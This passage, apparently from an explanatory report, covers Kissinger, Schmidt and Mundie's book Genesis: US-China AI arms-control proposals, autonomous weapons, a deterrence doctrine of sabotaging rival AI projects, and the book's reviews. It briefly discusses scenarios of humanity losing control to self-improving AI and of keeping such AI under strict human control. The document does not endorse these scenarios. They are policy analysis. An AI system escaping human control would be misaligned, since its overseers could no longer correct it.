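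The two positions are compatible only if both countries stop at the same point and each can check on the other. Schmidt ruled out a different kind of agreement, in which the two countries would build AI together. Some people in the industry wanted a shared laboratory modelled on CERN, the international physics centre near Geneva. Schmidt told PBS that he had hoped for years that the two countries would collaborate, but that there was "just no scenario" for such a laboratory because of political tension and conflicting values.

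Agreed limits require much less trust, and he supported them at Harvard. He and Graham Allison thought the rivals could agree to keep humans in charge of decisions to use weapons and to keep self-improving AI under strict human control. Kissinger and Allison had already looked to the history of nuclear weapons for guidance in *The Path to AI Arms Control*. According to Russia Matters, *Genesis* makes the same comparison, arguing that Washington kept negotiating with Moscow during the Cold War and now needs a similar process with Beijing.

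Mundie asked for something like a treaty. He told Marketplace that the nuclear powers had come to fear the spread of their weapons to others as well as attack by each other, and had spent about 70 years building controls in response. He wanted the governments most advanced in AI to do the same, and said the time they had was "not all that long". In his proposal, a shared trust system would let compliant AI systems work together and expose those that didn't comply. Governments could then use economic and political pressure to slow down the noncompliant systems.

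Both proposals depend on inspection, which would be difficult. A missile silo shows up in satellite photographs, but a system that has started to improve itself looks like any other program running in a data centre. If countries hide their research, as the essay predicts, each would have reason to suspect that the other had continued its work.

### Autonomous weapons

Weapons were the clearest candidate for a limit. At Harvard, Schmidt and Allison called for an international ban on automatic weapons that make their own decisions. But Schmidt told the SCSP audience a few weeks later that he didn't expect a treaty to reduce "the accuracy or automatic targeting" of weapons. A ban could in principle allow accurate weapons and forbid only the machine's decision to fire. Schmidt said of that boundary, "We haven't found that yet," and gave the example of a soldier who might order a drone to destroy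 a particular tank, or to search an area for any tank and destroy it.

Schmidt had strong military reasons for wanting weapons to be more autonomous. In Ukraine, which he had visited often, Russian jamming cut the link between drones and their operators as the drones neared their targets. A drone that could complete its attack without an operator would avoid this problem. He also argued that a $5,000 drone could destroy a $5 million tank, and he urged the Pentagon to buy cheap autonomous weapons instead of expensive crewed ones.

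He said on PBS that American policy lets a computer draw up a battle plan but requires a human to authorise it. He said that Russia and China had no such rule. But he doubted that human approval would be much of a check in an emergency. He asked the SCSP audience to imagine commanding a destroyer when the computer warns that a missile nobody can see will hit in 30 seconds. He thought almost every captain would fire, because the AI system would be their only source of information.

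In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, the authors also worry about how such wars would end. Human armies usually stop when the pain becomes intolerable, but a machine feels none. If nobody told a chess program how the game ends, they write, it could play on "to the very last pawn".

### What Schmidt and Mundie proposed later

In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The *Foreign Affairs* essay had warned of sabotage, and the new paper proposed using it as a deterrent. It argued that any state that tried to seize sole control of superintelligence should expect rivals to disable its project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. The three called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also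 wanted controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and more chip factories in the United States.

This gives a country a reason to stop even if it doesn't trust its rival. But it only works if each side spots the other's project in time and both agree on what counts as a bid for control. A mistake could start a war. The paper also differs sharply from Schmidt's advice to the SCSP audience that America should mount a national initiative to get to AGI first.

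By November 2025 he still saw no working agreement. He noted in his *TIME* essay that the nuclear powers had restricted exports of enriched uranium and plutonium, but that nothing comparable limited the spread of AI.

Mundie kept looking for common ground with China. *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*, a later New York Times column, reports his view that the two countries had "recreated mutually assured destruction" in cyberspace, since each could shut down the other's electricity grid. The column argues that AI agents now threaten both countries by giving small groups of attackers similar powers at little cost. Stanford University's *Fireside Chat with Thomas Friedman and Craig Mundie* traces his trust framework to conversations with American, European and Chinese leaders. He told Business Insider that countries might converge on shared "architectures of trust" or wall their AI systems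 off from one another.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The forecast about mathematicians came true later than Schmidt's dinner companion had expected. "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (OpenAI, October 2026) presented a proof by OpenAI's models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Within a day of the models finding it, the proof had been formalized in Lean, the tool Schmidt had helped to fund. "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere" (GeekRadar, December 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, that month. These results bear out the middle stage of Schmidt's account, but they don't settle how much AI scientists would speed up AI research.

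The date Schmidt gave for AI self-improvement has not arrived. Alma Mater's *Kissinger and the Future of AI* reports that he returned to Harvard in December 2025 and predicted that AI would improve itself within a few years. According to The Sociable, he said people in San Francisco expected this in two years and he would double that to four.

The claim that China was "six months behind" has held up better than the claim that it had "caught up". The best Chinese models still trail the best American ones by some months, and China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI (November 2026), in "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap", estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares only two sites. Still, if chips limit what AI scientists can do, the gap in computing power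 matters more than the gap between published models.

Schmidt told PBS that the Trump administration would "start with no regulation". It began by revoking President Biden's main AI order but later changed course. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. In "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", Lawfare (October 2026) judged the result to be licensing in practice. In September AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and six of them have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters (December 2026) in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external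 auditor". Schmidt's prediction on ABC that governments would regulate "because they'll have to" was more accurate.

The two governments have also started the kind of talks that *Genesis* recommends. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the new forum would meet by November. Two days later, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the forum comes with a channel for AI incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, President Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

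That second point is close to what Schmidt and Allison proposed at Harvard. Their other proposal, strict human control of self-improving AI, has made less visible progress. Chinese laboratory leaders now openly discuss recursive self-improvement, jacquesthibs reports, and one company, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

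## How was the book received?

Publishers Weekly, the American book-trade magazine, reviewed *Genesis* on 9 August 2024, five days before Little, Brown announced it, and concluded that it added nothing significant to the discussion of AI. Later reviewers ranged from frustrated to admiring. Most thought the authors had picked important questions, but they disagreed about how far the book answered them.

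### Endorsements and sales

Much of the praise for the book predates its publication. Little, Brown's announcement carried five endorsements, and the publisher's page had twelve by publication day. Publishers collect endorsements to sell books, so these aren't independent judgements. Four of the twelve endorsers (Graham Allison, Fareed Zakaria, Walter Isaacson and Sam Altman) also appeared with one of its authors during the launch. Satya Nadella hardly assessed the book in his endorsement. He wrote that its questions are best answered by putting "intelligent tools and technologies", which Microsoft sells, in people's hands.

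People soon mistook endorsements for reviews. When Schmidt spoke at Princeton University the day after publication, the university's president, Christopher Eisgruber, told the audience that reviewers were already hailing the book as "a profound exploration", a phrase from Isaacson's endorsement. Hachette UK's page for the July 2025 paperback lists fourteen quotations under "Reviews", ten of them advance endorsements. The other four include "wise and deeply sane" and the single word "Compelling".

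The publisher describes *Genesis* as a *New York Times*, *USA Today* and *Los Angeles Times* bestseller in its blurb on OverDrive, a library e-book service, but the lists from around the launch don't confirm this. Circana BookScan, which tracks American print sales, recorded 6,202 copies sold in the week ending 23 November, according to Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2024). That put *Genesis* 21st after five days on sale. The top title, by Jordan Peterson, sold 66,869 copies.

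*Genesis* isn't in the top 15 for the same week in LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2024). Low sales can't fully explain its absence, because Lisa Marie Presley's memoir came 13th despite selling two fewer copies by BookScan's count. The New York Times evidently counts differently from BookScan. *Genesis* is also missing from the top ten in the Los Angeles Times' *The week’s bestselling books, Dec. 8* (2024). The claims could still be true of another week or category.

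### The unfavourable and mixed reviews

The Publishers Weekly reviewer called the book "warmed-over" and complained that its forecasts swung between dystopia and utopia. The magazine lists the book at 176 pages, but the finished book has 288, so the reviewer may have read an early version.

Kirkus Reviews, another trade magazine, posted an unsigned review on 11 October 2024 with the verdict "Astute if often oddball insights". The reviewer highlighted the discussion of government and the possibility that people would object to surrendering their free will to a machine that always made the correct choice, while autocrats would be interested. The reviewer found the long section on living without work ingenious, but doubted that the subject was very controversial.

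The reviewer for Library Journal, which advises librarians on what to buy, was less impressed. The reviewer wrote that the first part of the book presents AI as an unstoppable force that most people will soon be unable to comprehend, but gives no persuasive or scientific arguments for this claim. The reviewer also warned that some readers may feel the book never gets beyond hypothesis.

Peter McCluskey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, posted the most detailed of the critical reviews on 31 December 2024, and it also appeared as *Book review* on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about the dangers of AI. McCluskey agreed that AI is a very big deal and carries big risks, but he found the book frustrating, abstract and hard to read. He made an exception for the passage on future wars, which suggests that armies may target humans less because humans will no longer affect the outcome.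 That claim is clear and comes with a reason, but it applies better to soldiers than to civilians, since an enemy would still have cause to attack the people who build and power the machines.

### The favourable reviews

Ajit Balakrishnan reviewed the book for the Indian newspaper *Business Standard* on 27 December 2024. He wrote that he had wondered what another AI book could offer him, but that his doubts vanished within ten minutes. He liked its optimism and its discussion of whether machines could learn values such as dignity. He also reasoned that anything by such an experienced trio had to be wise, which is a judgement of the authors rather than their arguments. He credits them with two sentences on the good and bad uses of technology that come from Niall Ferguson's foreword. He also dates Kissinger's work on the book to 2018, the year of an essay on AI in *The Atlantic* that Ferguson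 describes on the foreword's first page.

In *American Diplomacy* in February 2025, Sean J. Coleman, a retired US Navy man and former university administrator, singled out and agreed with the book's warning that a few companies could leave democratic governments too weak to influence AI. He named Google as one of those companies but didn't mention that Schmidt used to run it. He also attributed some views to Kissinger and others to Schmidt and Mundie, although the three signed no chapter separately, and he quoted almost nothing that would let a reader check these attributions.

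The reviewer for the New York Journal of Books recommended the book with more reservations. She or he praised its ambition and its insistence on aligning AI with human values, but found it hyperbolic, too respectful of Kissinger and at risk of becoming outdated quickly. The reviewer also called the book "The Age of AI", the title of Kissinger and Schmidt's previous one.

Reviews continued well after the launch. The scholarly journal *International Affairs* published a two-page review by James Lockhart of the University of Texas at El Paso in September 2025.

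### Too little evidence

Publishers Weekly and Library Journal both complained that the book's claims were unsupported. The book does have notes, which start on page 223 and are followed by an index on page 241, according to its contents page. But the claims these reviewers criticized were about the future, which notes can't document.

Kirkus repeats the book's claim that the average AI supercomputer is already 120 million times faster than the human brain. Speed is not the same as ability, since a pocket calculator does arithmetic much faster than any person but understands nothing. Even a carefully sourced ratio wouldn't show that AI will pass beyond human comprehension, which Library Journal wanted the authors to establish.

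Publishers Weekly made two more specific criticisms. It said the authors neglect the known limitations of AI. That is somewhat harsh, since the New York Journal of Books quotes them calling today's systems "deeply flawed", though calling them flawed does not amount to analysing the flaws. Publishers Weekly also said that their only reason for thinking machines could become sentient is a belief that technological progress is inevitable. Elsewhere they deny that AI systems feel fear or insecurity. To hold both views, they need to explain what would have to change in a machine before it could feel something.

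Schmidt gave a partial answer at Princeton, saying "I don't know the answers" and suggesting that graduate students write dissertations on the "20 or 30 questions" in the book. That would be a reasonable defence of a book that set out to ask questions, but it is weaker here because Little, Brown advertised the book as containing an "inspiring and effective strategy" and helping readers make smart decisions.

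Kissinger had made a similar objection to Schmidt, who recalled at Princeton that when he was being optimistic, Kissinger would tell him that everything he was saying was "inconsistent with any historical record". Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, attributes the book's optimism to Schmidt and Mundie and its repeated warnings to Kissinger. If he is right, the swings that annoyed Publishers Weekly came partly from a disagreement that the authors did not resolve in the book.

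Ferguson's foreword contains some of the historical evidence that the critics wanted. After the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, scientists needed little more than five years to build a bomb, but the first nuclear power plant didn't start up until 1951. The world now has about 12,500 nuclear warheads and 436 reactors. Ferguson concludes that nobody should assume people will use AI mainly for good. The counts aren't really comparable, because one reactor can supply a city for decades while a single country may stockpile thousands of warheads. The delay between the bomb and the power plant supports his point better.

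### Vague recommendations

Publishers Weekly dismissed the book's advice to develop AI in line with humanity's "moral convictions" as a "vague cop-out". Balakrishnan approvingly quoted a similar passage, which describes agreement on human values as "the philosophical, diplomatic and legal task of the century".

"Cop-out" is too strong. The Washington Times reported that *Genesis* makes definite proposals, including separate machine rules for each country and having no AGI rather than a misaligned one. Balakrishnan adds that it wants regulators to insist on inclusive training data and on training methods that the public can examine. People could disagree with any of these proposals. But the recommendations are less detailed on the harder problems. Somebody would have to write and enforce the "baseline constraints" on each country's rules. *Genesis* also tells scientists to find "technical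 measures" that would build safeguards into every AI system, but they would still need a method for doing this.

McCluskey had a different kind of vagueness in mind. He couldn't tell whether the authors thought human extinction would be worse than the end of democracy. Ferguson's foreword reproduces six outcomes that they foresee from the race to build a supreme AI:

- Humanity loses control during a contest among many rivals who all fear one another.
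- One winner dominates everybody else, without the checks and balances that used to give others some security.
- Several kinds of superior intelligence emerge, and none is supreme.
- The companies that own AI gain overwhelming social, economic, military and political power.
- AI becomes most important, and lasts longest, in religious organisations instead of states.
- Uncontrolled open-source release gives small groups or tribes weaker but still substantial AI.

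These are specific enough to tell apart, and the last resembles the "proliferation" that Schmidt worried about after DeepSeek's release. But the list includes no probabilities or order of importance, so a minister who could prepare for only two of them would not know which to choose. McCluskey's complaint is well supported here, since the list treats a permanent loss of human control the same way as a change in religious life.

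McCluskey made a weaker objection to a sentence about the security dilemma that awaits in the "years, months, weeks, and days" before the first superintelligence. He suspected that Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie believed superintelligence would arrive on an identifiable day, but the countdown may be only a figure of speech.

### Dated technology

McCluskey thought the descriptions of current AI were the weakest part of the book. *Genesis* predicts phases in which machine intelligence "may feel eerily similar to the intelligence of the animals". McCluskey replied that this might have fitted the best systems around 2021 or 2022, but that by the end of 2024 they were more like human children. Schmidt said at Princeton, one day after publication, that AI systems were testing at 80 or 90 per cent of graduate-level knowledge in every field, which supports McCluskey's criticism.

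McCluskey's second example is less convincing. The authors write that researchers have lately been working on "groundedness", a reliable relationship between a machine's representations and reality. McCluskey said this was true in 2022 but that people increasingly treated the problem as solved. But AI models still output confident-sounding falsehoods, so the authors were right to treat groundedness as unfinished work, even if "lately" was out of date.

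He also questioned their cautious optimism about brain-computer interfaces. He thought they either expected too much from the implants or underestimated how quickly AI was advancing. The difference in pace is a serious problem for anyone hoping implants will let people keep up with AI, because surgeons have to test an implant in patients over years, while a company can replace an AI model within months.

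McCluskey guessed that some of the dated material came from a long delay after Kissinger wrote it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Schmidt and Mundie had months after Kissinger's death to revise the passages on technology, the subject they knew best. Ferguson didn't sign his foreword until July 2024. The New York Journal of Books was more forgiving and attributed the problem to how fast the field moves.

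### Prose and deference to Kissinger

McCluskey found the style "peculiarly alien" and wondered whether Kissinger's German intellectual background contributed to it. He lost patience with the historical stories at the beginning and couldn't see their relevance. He quotes a passage containing a series of unanswered questions that readers have to keep in mind as they go: whether networked machines would be more opaque than single ones, whether people could judge them good or evil, and whether all this would make people more passive.

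Other parts are easier to follow. Ferguson quotes a passage from near the end that compares the same restraint to an anchor in a storm and to a rein that holds people back. *Genesis* follows this image with a definite prediction that fearful countries will slow their own work and sabotage that of others, while confident ones will hide their abilities and speed up in secret.

In their memorial to Kissinger at the front of the book, Schmidt and Mundie write that they wanted to preserve the originality of his thinking and the distinct tone of his voice. Kirkus called the memorial "worshipful", and the New York Journal of Books thought that deference to Kissinger sometimes weakened the book's questioning.

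The memorial gives them reason to think so, because it presents Kissinger as the main architect of the effort to save humanity from nuclear catastrophe. Ferguson gives a more complicated account in the foreword, a few pages earlier. In the 1950s Kissinger argued that the United States should be able to fight a limited nuclear war. Many people found this shocking, the strategist Thomas Schelling doubted that anyone could keep such a war limited, and Kissinger himself later backed away from the argument. Genesis draws lessons for AI from the nuclear age and could have made good use of his change of mind.

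McCluskey, though, thought the book mattered mainly because of Kissinger's name. *Genesis* refers without criticism to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. McCluskey expected Kissinger's reputation to make some political and military leaders take those risks more seriously. He recommended the book to people who trust Kissinger's forecasts much more than those of people connected with technology companies, which is odd because two of its three authors are technology executives. The modest first-week sales don't count against his prediction, since he had only a small number of leaders in mind.
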